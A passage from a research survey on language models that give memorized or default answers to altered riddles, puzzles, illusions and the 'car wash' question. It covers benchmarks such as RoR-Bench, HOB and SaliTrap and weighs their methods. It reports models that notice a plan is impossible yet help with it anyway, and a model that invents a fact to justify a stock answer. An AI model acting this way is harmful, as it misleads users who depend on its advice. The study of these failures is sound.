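once to the genuine riddles and once to the altered ones. The terms $u$ and $v$ allow for some models being better overall and some riddles being harder. The quantity $e^{\beta}$ is an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a correct answer change when recall rises by one standard deviation. It was 1.43 for genuine riddles and 0.76 for altered ones. A model that remembered a riddle better was more likely to solve it and less likely to solve its altered twin.

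This is stronger evidence of retrieval than a drop in accuracy alone. If a model is retrieving a remembered answer, remembering the riddle should help it with the original version and hurt it with the altered one, whereas general ability should help with both. Accuracy could also drop because the altered riddles are badly worded or unfairly scored, or because models look for tricks in everything that sounds like a riddle. But none of those explanations predicts that the drop will depend on how well a particular model remembers a particular riddle.

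The effect is fairly small, though, compared with the 34-point gap between genuine and altered riddles. Starting from the average scores, one standard deviation more recall would raise accuracy on a genuine riddle from 85% to about 89% and lower it on the altered one from 51% to about 44%. The effect may look small partly because the measure tests memory for the wording of the question and not for its solution. Qwen3.5 paraphrased many riddles closely but recited only one, and it may have known the answers just as well. A general expectation of tricks probably accounts for some of the rest of the gap.

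Remembering a riddle doesn't force a model to give the original answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still got 86% of the altered ones right. It looked for a trick in only about 3% of them, and the study doesn't explain why it was so different.

### The same logic in a new setting

Another test for memory keeps the altered puzzle's logic and replaces its story. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, took 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial with a small edit. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The solver has to work out whether they can all end up the same color.

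They can't all become one color. A meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, which changes its remainder after division by 3 in the same way as lowering it by 1. Counts that start with different remainders therefore always have different remainders. For everyone to be one color, the other two counts must both be zero and so have equal remainders. But 13, 15 and 17 leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2, so no two counts can ever be zero at the same time.

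The edited version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon.

Every model did worse on the trivial versions than on the hard originals. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, and OpenAI's o3, which did best on the trivial versions, fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. The researchers then reworded 64 of the trivial puzzles, keeping the same easy logic. In the reworded chameleon puzzle, when fans of two football clubs meet, both switch to a third club. All nine models tested on the reworded puzzles scored 5 to 19 percentage points higher than on the trivial puzzles in their familiar wording. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, so it could evidently handle the logic of many puzzles that it failed in their familiar wording.

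Some models recovered only partly. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on the originals in this set, 50% on the trivial versions and 59% in the new setting. Football fans who convert in pairs still resemble the chameleons, so the new story may not have removed the cue entirely. Two language models drafted the new versions, and although the researchers checked them, some may be clearer than the old ones.

The idea of measuring memorization by small changes goes back a little further. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out from their statements who is which. The researchers trained two models on such puzzles, altered the puzzles and computed

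$$\text{LiMem} = \frac{\text{number solved} - \text{number still solved after the change}}{\text{total number}}$$

A model that solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 40 of those after they are changed scores 0.5. Scores on the training puzzles reached about 0.5 for the hardest ones, which had eight characters. Swapping the roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, cut accuracy almost to zero. That failure seems to come more from a default meaning of the word "knight" than from memory of any one puzzle.

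As the two models memorized their training puzzles, they also got better at new ones, including puzzles with a different number of characters. Xie and colleagues concluded that the models learned to reason as well as memorize. A model that gives the old answer to an altered puzzle may therefore still be able to solve the altered version, as Malek and colleagues' example with football fans also suggests.

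A published solution doesn't always become a default. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removes clues from published logic puzzles until several solutions fit. If models remembered the published solution, they should prefer it. Their answers clustered on certain solutions much more than chance would produce, but not on the published ones. Three models gave the published solution at most 1.3 percentage points more often than a forecast based on simple solving procedures, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The models may not have seen these puzzles in training. Even if they had, a grid of names and attributes is harder to remember than "the horse is called Friday", and websites repeat it less often.

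Memory of a specific puzzle can also be hard to tell apart from broader habits. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removes example sentences from UK Linguistics Olympiad puzzles, which ask solvers to work out the rules of an unfamiliar language. Three leading models sometimes gave answers that could not be worked out from the remaining examples. The models may have remembered the published answers or filled the gap with patterns from languages they knew better.

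### Optical illusions that are real differences

The same problem appears with pictures. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles of the same size look different because larger circles surround one and smaller circles surround the other. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, drew versions of ten famous illusions in which the apparent effect was real, so that, for example, one circle really was bigger. He showed them to eight models that read images. The three leading models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, called most of these pictures illusions.

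The models did even worse when the question began by falsely calling the picture a visual illusion, but a trusting person might have believed that too. The simple control pictures, such as two plain blocks of different brightness, were more revealing because the leading models described some of them as illusions as well. Perhaps a question such as "Which block is brighter?" was enough to trigger the stock answer, whatever the picture showed.

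Ullman's pictures could not show whether the models failed to see the difference or saw it and gave the usual answer regardless. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, separated these possibilities with 27 illusions and a matched set of pictures without the misleading surroundings. They asked two opposite questions about each picture, for example whether the circles are the same and whether they are different, and required both answers to be right. GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the classic illusions and 4.5% when the difference was real. On the control pictures it fell from 96.6% to 52.2%. The researchers divide the first drop by the second:

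$$R = \frac{91.72 - 4.45}{96.55 - 52.24} \approx 1.97$$

The drop in the controls shows that GPT-5 often missed a real difference even when nothing around the shapes resembled an illusion, so poor vision explains part of its failure. But independent guesses would get both answers right a quarter of the time, so GPT-5's score of 4.5% means that the familiar picture biased it toward the familiar answer. A small Qwen model had an $R$ of only 0.13, which Sun and colleagues attribute to limits in its vision rather than to memory. They conclude that models repeat the old answer for different reasons. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026) describes a later competition entry that edits the pictures to make them look less like famous illusions.

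### When a borrowed argument gives the right answer

Studies that examine models' reasoning as well as their answers show how models come to apply remembered solutions to new problems. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants they had written. The best models solved nearly all the originals, but none solved more than 60% of the variants.

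| Closed models | Variants solved | Open models | Variants solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.7% | Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | Phi 4 | 32.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% | Llama 3.1 | 30.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% | InternLM | 26.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3% | Mistral 7B | 22.1% |
| GPT-4o | 29.5% | | |

In one original puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room of fire, a room of assassins and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three years. He should choose the lions, because they will have starved to death. In a variant, the lions haven't eaten in three days. A model still chose them, explaining that after three days without food they would be dead or too weak to be dangerous. The response included the changed number, but the model made up a fact about lions that supported the old answer.

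Mukhopadhyay and colleagues sorted the individual steps of such arguments into five categories:

- **Logically sound step:** a correct premise leads validly to a correct conclusion.
- **Deductive failure:** a correct premise leads to an incorrect conclusion.
- **Compounded failure:** both the premise and the conclusion are incorrect.
- **Fortuitous correctness:** a flawed premise happens to lead to a correct conclusion.
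- **Declarative statement:** the step repeats a clue or an earlier finding and concludes nothing new.

They applied the scheme to 50 solutions by the five open models. About half of the steps were sound, and between a quarter and a third were failures of the second or third kind. Less than 6% were fortuitously correct.

This category is close to right answers that the question did not guide, but the figure is a poor estimate of how common they are. It counts steps rather than final answers. GPT-4o assigned the labels, which matched those of human judges only 71% of the time. Its instructions also differed from the definition. It had to assume that the premise was true and decide whether the conclusion followed, so a false conclusion that followed from a false premise could have counted as fortuitously correct, and a true conclusion that didn't follow could have counted as a failure.

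Malek and colleagues give a better indication, because they checked whole solutions for material that the model had wrongly carried over from the original puzzle. For o1, 38 of the 97 solutions to the trivial puzzles contained such material. Six of those 38 still reached the right answer, making up about a tenth of all o1's right answers. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 19 right answers, or roughly two-thirds, came from solutions with such material. Some of this material may have been harmless padding, so these figures are an upper limit on how many right answers depended on it.

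o1 correctly answered that the 15, 15 and 17 chameleons can all become the same color, but its reasoning was flawed. It computed the remainders from the original puzzle and found that they don't rule out an all-maroon island, which doesn't prove that the chameleons can reach that state. The part of the solution that the researchers published never gives the obvious argument, that the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and turn maroon. A grader who checked only the final answer would have missed this gap.

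### Is the stock answer a reasonable guess?

A serious objection to calling any of this a failure is that text resembling a famous riddle usually is that riddle. If one word is different, the person may have mistyped it, and the most helpful reply may well be the solution to the riddle they meant.

In a classic puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variant from *PHANTOM RECALL*, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. One leading model wrote that it would interpret this as picking a direction at random, and answered 3/4. The researchers count this as an error, but the wording is odd, and the model's response acknowledged this and stated the assumption it made. Two other models also answered 3/4, but they didn't mention "clockwise" as a problem, and nothing in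 their responses suggests that they had detected the change.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the misprint explanation in *Recitation over Reasoning*. They built RoR-Bench, a Chinese benchmark of 158 pairs of simple text problems. One original asks when two cars will meet if they set out toward each other from cities 300 km apart, at 60 and 70 km/h. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet. Models scored 52 points lower on the altered problems on average. When the researchers assured the models that the problems were correct and told them to follow the literal meaning, scores on the altered problems were still 47 points below the original scores.

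The instruction narrowed the gap by about 5 points on average and 11 for o1. If the models had been silently correcting misprints, it should have closed most of the gap. It also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%. Yan and colleagues found that models given the instruction often became too strict about wording, for instance by refusing to say whether a game was fair until someone defined fairness.

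Showing nine of the models the original problem and its solution before the altered one raised their scores by an average of 5 points. This is surprising, because the example could have strengthened the pull of the old answer. Perhaps having both versions in the context made the difference easier to detect. Five solved examples of other altered problems raised scores by about 10 points, but most of the gap remained.

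The misprint explanation is only half of the objection, because a model could take a question exactly as written and still treat it as having a catch. Thirty-two of the altered problems in RoR-Bench have no solution, such as finding the odd ball with a balance that doesn't weigh accurately. None of the nine models for which the paper gives detailed results identified more than 15% of them as unsolvable. A literal reading didn't keep the models from treating these problems as solvable, as nearly all homework problems are.

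Fascendini and colleagues answer this half when they point out that the models don't check whether a particular riddle has a catch. Their answer is strongest where the check is easy. The altered cowboy riddle contains nothing that needs explaining, and a reasoner who noticed this would have strong evidence against a trick. But every riddle of this form ends by asking how something is possible, which people rarely ask about something ordinary. The question is therefore some evidence of a catch, and the researchers deliberately kept it in the altered versions.

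### Are the altered riddles fair?

Some altered items have more than one defensible answer. In one of Fascendini and colleagues' original puzzles, a prisoner will be hanged if he lies and beheaded if he tells the truth, and he saves himself by saying that he will be hanged. In the altered version, a truthful prisoner goes free, so any true statement saves him. The old paradoxical answer still works, and it counts as correct under the lenient scoring. Another original describes a number that stays the same when you double it and then multiply by 4, which must be zero. In the altered version, you double it and then divide by 2. The answer key lists only "any number", although zero also works.

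Faulty riddles can't account for most of the result. Each riddle is worth 3.3 percentage points, so about ten of the thirty altered riddles would have to be unanswerable to produce a 34-point gap. That is very unlikely, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% and the human participants scored 80.5%.

*PHANTOM RECALL* is more exposed to this criticism. In one of its items, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without a bridge and without getting any fur wet. The familiar answer, that the river was frozen, doesn't fit a hot day, and the answer key says the dog is bald. That answer is as much a trick as the frozen river, so the item can't show whether a model has stopped looking for tricks. The researchers rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to narrow the possible answers, and this item became a choice between a frozen river and a bald dog.

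The riddle study is also limited because it ran none of its nine models in thinking mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. It asked for a single definitive answer and one sentence of explanation, so its scores reflect quick answers that left the models little room to notice a changed word.

They also describe models that developers have since replaced. The closest evidence for newer models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 easy questions in November 2026. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of individual questions correctly, but on average they got all four versions right in only 85.8% of families.

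Kelly and colleagues present the difference as a lack of reliability. Independent mistakes would produce a difference of about the same size, since a model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get four in a row right 89% of the time. The figures therefore give little evidence that models regularly fail one version of a question when they can answer the others. Of the remaining errors, 73% were in visual perception. However, the researchers chose questions that were simple, relatable and surprising to fail, not questions that resembled a famous puzzle, so a model could do very well on this exam and still give the familiar answer to an altered puzzle.

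## Why do models advise walking to the car wash?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin asked four chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash his car. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, which would have left the car at home. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, his post about it drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

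"Walk" looks like a base-rate answer rather than a memorized one, since this question, unlike the cowboy riddle, had no famous solution. On most errands only the person has to make the trip, so distance is a good guide to how to travel. Almost everyone would walk 50 meters to buy a coffee but drive 10 kilometers for one. A model that learned this pattern from what people write would give good advice about most short trips.

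The car has to be at the car wash to be washed. This is a hidden constraint, an unstated fact that determines which action can achieve the goal. Driving is right whether the car wash is 50 meters or 10 kilometers away, so the distance is a distractor. It is more tempting than the neighbor's shampoo in the arithmetic problem because distance would decide the answer to nearly every other question of this form.

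### How often do models say "walk"?

Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked 53 models Kévin's question through Opper, a company that offers access to many models in one place. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. On the first try, 42 chose to walk. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Thirty-three never chose to drive, and only five chose it every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (2.0 Flash Lite, 3 Flash and 3 Pro).

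The models that recommended walking usually cited the short distance (50 meters) and the fuel saved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that someone might need to drive the car into an automatic wash, but it called this the only reason to drive and still recommended walking.

Perplexity's Sonar correctly answered "drive" on the first try, but its reason had nothing to do with where the car was. The response said that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 meters. The next ten runs gave the same argument but concluded each time that the person should walk.

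Some people blamed the question. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a social media user who called it "stupid and unclear". The complaint has some merit, because people rarely ask whether to walk or drive unless both are possible, so a listener might guess that the car is already at the car wash. When a survey company gave 10,000 people the same choice for Wunderlich, only 71.5% chose to drive. Some of the others may have assumed the car was already there, and some probably clicked too fast.

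This reading doesn't explain most of the models' answers. Walking saves fuel only if the person would otherwise drive the car there, so a model that recommends walking to save fuel is treating the car as still at home. Claude Opus 4.5 may be an exception, because it advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which makes sense only if the car is already there.

### Moving the car wash farther away

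If "walk" is a default that depends on distance, models should switch to "drive" as the distance grows. *The Model Says Walk* reports a test of this on seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so the researchers could read the probabilities directly. They scored each model by $s$, the log-odds of walking against driving, which is positive when the model favors walking and negative when it favors driving. They computed $s$ for both a car wash and a coffee shop at 14 distances, from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, and averaged each score over five wordings of the question.

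They compared two ways in which the need to bring the car could affect the answer. It could gate the decision, which means ruling out walking altogether. The car-wash score would then stay below zero at every distance $d$:

$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) < 0 \quad \text{for all } d$$

Or it could only shift the decision, by pushing a score that still depends on distance toward driving by some fixed amount $\delta$:

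$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta, \qquad \delta < 0$$

The results looked much more like a shift. In all seven models, the car-wash score fell as the distance grew, and the curve had a similar shape to the one for coffee. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97.

| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average shift | Shortest tested distance at which the model favored driving to the car wash |
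|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3 8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3 14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3 32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5 27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

Six of the seven models favored walking to a nearby car wash, and Qwen3 32B still favored walking when the car wash was 1 kilometer away. The pattern was the same when the errand was filling the tank at a gas station or replacing a flat tire at a tire shop. When the places were at their original distances of 50 to 100 meters, these six models favored driving for only 9 of 108 combinations of model and wording.

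### Why one model got it right

GPT-OSS 120B favored driving to the car wash at every distance. Its answers alone don't show that, unlike the other models, it accounted for the need to have the car there.

The scores suggest instead that GPT-OSS 120B was right because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. For coffee 10 meters away, it scored only +0.9, which makes walking about two and a half times as probable as driving. The need to bring the car lowered its score by 2.5 on average, and subtracting that from +0.9 gives −1.6, so driving wins. (The measured score was −2.1, because the shift at 10 meters was a little larger than average.) Qwen3.5 27B had almost the same average shift, −2.4, but it started from +6.1, so its score stayed above zero and walking still won.

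Qwen3 4B, by contrast, had the largest average shift of the seven models, about four times that of GPT-OSS 120B, yet it favored walking to the car wash more strongly than any other. Some models generally produce more extreme log-odds, so the sizes of their shifts aren't strictly comparable. Still, a model's answer to the car-wash question is clearly a poor guide to how much the errand affected it.

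Wunderlich's test confirms that GPT-OSS 120B had not mastered the problem, since it chose to drive in only one of ten runs. Wunderlich's models gave reasons with their answers, while the distance experiment read off the probabilities before the model had written anything. The distance experiment's scores therefore measure which answer a model initially favors, which may not match the advice it would give. GPT-OSS 20B favored walking to the coffee shop even at 100 kilometers, but it seems very unlikely to recommend that walk after writing out any reasons.

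### Is a shift the wrong way to decide?

A score can reasonably fall with distance if there is some chance that the car is already at the car wash. A careful reasoner could add up the evidence in log-odds, as in the prior-and-evidence account of distraction, and still favor driving at every distance, because the errand is stronger evidence for driving than even the shortest distance is for walking. The six models that favored walking went wrong because they gave the errand too little weight.

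Other experiments by the same researchers show that a shift can be large enough for a model to choose correctly. One experiment varied the price at a cheap shop, from nothing to $500, when the shop could not provide the service the person needed. In another, the person had to get a large purchase home, and the distance varied. The scores again tended to rise and fall with those of a control question, but five of six models made the right choice at every price, and four of six at every distance.

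The shift was also less constant than the high correlations suggest. Any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate strongly, even if the gap between them changes. For Qwen3 8B, the gap between the coffee shop and the car wash was 8.8 at 10 meters but averaged 4.9 over all distances.

It is also unclear how much of the shift came from the need to bring the car. The coffee-shop questions change both the errand and the place, so the word "car" alone could explain some of it. The researchers also changed only the errand, so that the person wanted to buy a coffee but the nearby business was still a car wash. This had a fairly small effect, and not always in the expected direction. If the models had been responding mainly to the need to bring the car, removing that need should have moved them consistently toward walking.

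Changing the distance had a larger effect than changing the errand in the six models that favored walking, but how much larger depended on the replacement words. For Qwen3.5 27B, changing the distance to 100 kilometers changed the score 9.2 times as much as changing the errand to buying coffee. With vaguer replacements ("not far from my home" and "take care of something"), the ratio was 1.2. The two replacements in each comparison are not equally drastic, so these ratios don't measure how much weight a model gives to each part of the question.

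### Other hidden constraints

The researchers then built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to find out how widespread the problem is. Of its 500 prompts, 142 are basic scenarios with a hidden constraint. Each scenario includes a detail that makes the wrong choice attractive, such as a short distance or a low price. They gave each prompt to 14 models ten times, and another model graded the answers.

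On the 142 scenarios, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average. They did much worse when an object had to be present at the destination.

| Hidden constraint | Example | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An object must be present | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| A step or time window matters | The store is closed | 81.7% |
| The business must offer the service | A gas station may not repair tires | 83.9% |
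| The means must be capable of the job | A person can't carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition must hold | A car with a flat tire isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |

Questions in the first row were the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. Accuracy ranged from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-OSS 120B, the model that always favored driving in the distance experiment, got 31.7% on these questions and had the lowest overall score, 70.6%.

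One possible reason is that questions of the other types tend to mention the obstacle. A question about carrying a sofa mentions the sofa, and a question about a flat tire mentions the tire. The car-wash question mentions the car but doesn't give its location, and both options get the person to the car wash. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because HOB pairs the need for an object to be present only with details about closeness or efficiency. Closeness was the most misleading kind of detail in the benchmark, with a mean accuracy of 74.0%, so some of the difficulty may come from the short distances.

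HOB also varies how strongly the misleading detail points to the wrong choice. In one scenario, the car wash is 50 meters from the front door, a ten-minute walk away, or about 2 miles away. Across 19 scenarios with three such versions, mean accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest detail to 76.1% with the middle one and 84.3% with the weakest, which agrees with the distance experiment.

Most people would drive 2 miles on any errand, so even a model that used only the distance would get that version right. The improvement therefore doesn't show that more models accounted for the need to have the car there. Checking whether a right answer depends on that constraint requires a matching question without it. The same researchers later built CORE-100, a set of such pairs, to test this.

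### Tasks that can't be done at all

To answer the car-wash question correctly, a model only has to choose driving over walking, whereas SaliTrap, the benchmark that *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* introduced in July 2026, requires it to reject the task. SaliTrap's 1,145 items are requests for help with plans that can't work, and they include numbers that make a calculation seem appropriate.

In one item, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand, at most 8 kilograms at a time, using an ordinary open funnel. Each trip costs 8 yuan, and the question is how many trips are needed and the total cost. The arithmetic gives 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would run out of the bottom of the funnel. In another item, a shopper plans to pay a supermarket with amusement-park tokens and asks how much change to expect.

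The researchers tested 12 models and counted a trap as avoided only if the model identified the problem and declined to do the task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models avoided fewer than 30% of the traps, and MiniMax M2.7 avoided 8.8%.

These rates don't estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers selected items that caused failures. They tested each candidate on four strong models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. If a model detected the problem too easily, they had the item rewritten to hide it better, and they kept only items that had produced a failure. These four models are also among the 12 in the results, so the selection may have put them at a particular disadvantage.

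Avoidance was lower for items that contained more numbers, within each of the benchmark's four categories. This suggests that the effects of distractors add up, as they did in the arithmetic experiments. But these were different items, and the ones with more numbers may also have been harder in other ways.

### Noticing the problem and carrying on

Models often noticed that a plan couldn't work and then helped with it anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of the items and Kimi K2 on 42.4%. The researchers report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after noticing a problem, but that figure excludes every case in which it noticed the problem and avoided the trap. With those cases included, it complied in about 56% of the responses that showed any awareness of the problem. The same calculation gives about 17% for Claude Opus 4.7.

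Some of these responses may have been reasonable. A model could point out that sand will run through the funnel and then give the number of trips in case the worker finds a bucket. The scoring would probably count this as a failure, even though the model warned the worker.

To find out whether the models had the relevant knowledge, the researchers took the cases in which four of them had noticed the problem but complied, and asked again without the surrounding task. For the sand item, they asked only whether it is true that a funnel can't hold sand. The models gave a correct explanation in 90.1% to 96.5% of cases. Keeping the original task but adding a hint that it might be impossible worked about as well for three models, but in only 60.1% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6.

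The researchers concluded that the task had suppressed knowledge the models had. This is convincing for the cases they tested, but those were the cases most likely to support their claim, because the model had already mentioned the problem in its first response. They did not repeat the experiment on the responses that never mentioned a problem, where the model might have lacked the knowledge. The bare statements also all described real impossibilities, so a model that tended to agree with whatever it read could have done well.

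Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of two open-weight models as they processed questions based on HOB. Its accuracy in detecting whether the hidden constraint applied was 94.5% for Qwen3 14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS 20B. However, HOB's versions with and without a constraint usually also differ in length and wording, so the classifier may have relied partly on those differences.

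Simple instructions also improved the SaliTrap scores. When the researchers told GLM-5.1 to check first whether the tools and conditions made the task possible, it avoided 57.4% of the traps, up from 25.9%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rose from 13.4% to 42.5%. But every SaliTrap item describes something impossible, so a model that objected to every plan would get a perfect score. The experiment doesn't show whether the instruction also made the models reject plans that would have worked.

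### Have newer models solved it?

Many people have discussed the original question, and Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, argues that it no longer works as a test because models have learned it from the web. If so, the question now resembles the famous riddles, and "drive" may be a memorized answer that doesn't depend on where the car is.

Some models still choose walking. In an informal poll by Opper, with one vote per model, GPT-5.5 chose to drive and explained that walking would leave the car behind. Claude Opus 4.7 chose to walk, even though it mentioned that a driver would arrive in the car that needed washing. In another Opper poll, the undated *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 votes were for walking.

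Less familiar questions are a better test. In July 2026, CORE-100 tested ten models on 16 questions in which an object had to be at the destination. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly every time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 96% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 47%, about the same as guessing between the two options. One question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, and on average the ten models said to drive only 46% of the time. Nobody appears to have published results on such questions for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.

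## Does longer reasoning prevent the fallback?

Many of the failures on riddles and errands came from models that had little opportunity to reason. Fascendini and colleagues ran their riddles without thinking mode, and the car-wash distance experiment measured the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" before the model had written a word. Longer reasoning lets a model check its stock answer, but it also gives a distractor or a familiar solution more chances to affect the result.

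### What writing out the steps changes

On the car-wash question, good reasoning would state the goal of getting the car washed, notice that the car must be there, and reject "walk" because it leaves the car at home. How much this helps depends on how often the model writes the requirement down. If $x$ is the question, $r$ a possible piece of reasoning and $a$ an answer, then

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

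Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "drive", 95% of the time when it first writes that the car must be at the car wash, and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it writes this in 20% of its runs, it answers correctly 23% of the time. If a better prompt raises that 20% to 90%, it answers correctly 86% of the time.

The model may rarely write the requirement down, perhaps because its reasoning focuses on a distractor. Its answer may also be fixed before the reasoning starts, so that "drive" is about equally likely whatever the reasoning contains. In that case, longer reasoning would only add more justification for the stock answer.

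Reasoning overrides some defaults. People usually take "some of the guests left" to mean that not all of them did, although the sentence is true even if everyone left. In *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), thinking made most of the tested models less likely to add such meanings to at least one of the words "some" and "or". This isn't always an improvement, since a speaker who says "some" usually means "not all". *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, thinking models recovered from their own errors two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-following models. On LogiQA2, a logic test that the researchers class as pattern matching, the ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher.

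The benefit seems to be smaller when the correct answer is surprising. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on the effects of real policies. One of its cases is a fine for parents who collect their children late from daycare, which famously made lateness more common. Step-by-step reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 17.3 in general, but this factor shrank when the true result was counterintuitive:

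$$17.3 \times 0.278 \approx 4.8$$

If a model had a 20% chance of being right, the first factor would raise it to 81% and the second to 55%. The researchers suggest that the reasoning starts from the same intuition as the quick answer, and that later steps only partly correct it. Accuracy did not measurably depend on how often other papers had cited a finding, so these errors look more like base-rate answers than memorized ones.

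### When the reasoning takes up the distractor

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. In one task, they tell the model that it has an apple and an orange, add irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and ask how many fruits it has, which is always two.

The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. First, they asked the models for more or less reasoning. When questions included irrelevant probabilities, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with little or no reasoning to between 85% and 90% with a lot. Second, they let the models choose the length, collected five responses to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1 got about 70% right in its shortest responses and 30% in its longest. The first comparison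 is better evidence that longer reasoning does harm, because in the second a model may have written more because it was already confused. OpenAI's o3 had steadier accuracy, but it also wrote less.

The written reasoning suggests how this happens. Models reasoned about the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the details. They also tended to try to use everything in the prompt, which is sensible when all of it is relevant.

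Gema and colleagues did not find this decline on GSM-IC, the arithmetic problems with one added sentence, or on several standard arithmetic tests. They designed their new tasks to elicit the decline.

In another of their tasks, longer reasoning led models away from a good default. The models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, correlating at 0.73 with the real grades. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it other students' facts and grades largely fixed this. Longer reasoning can therefore hurt accuracy whether the obvious answer is wrong or roughly right.

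The largest test of distractors on reasoning models is NoisyBench, from *Lost in the Noise*. It combines eleven existing tests of document search, reasoning, safety-related behavior and tool use. Seven models answered each question with no added text, with a random document, with an unrelated chat history, and with a distractor that a language model had written to resemble the question. The table shows how much of its average score each model lost.

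| Model | Random document | Unrelated chat | Question-like distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0% | 19.6% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 19.3% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.3% | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 15.1% | 23.8% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 15.2% | 16.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 22.6% | 20.4% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 64.2% | 29.2% | 80.6% |

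The averages exaggerate the damage because they are harmonic means. For $n$ scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the harmonic mean is

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_i 1/x_i}$$

and a single score near zero drags it down. The smallest DeepSeek model scored 0.8% on one of the tool-use tests with the question-like distractor, which accounts for most of its 80.6% loss. With an ordinary average, its loss is about 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 29% instead of 38.3%. These are still large losses.

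We know the default answer in advance for one of the eleven tests, BBQ, which checks whether models rely on social stereotypes when answering questions about people. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 94% to 60.5% with the question-like distractor, but only to 90% with a random document. (The paper's text attributes the larger drop to random distractors, but its results table lists it under the question-like ones.) These scores don't show how many of the new errors were stereotyped answers.

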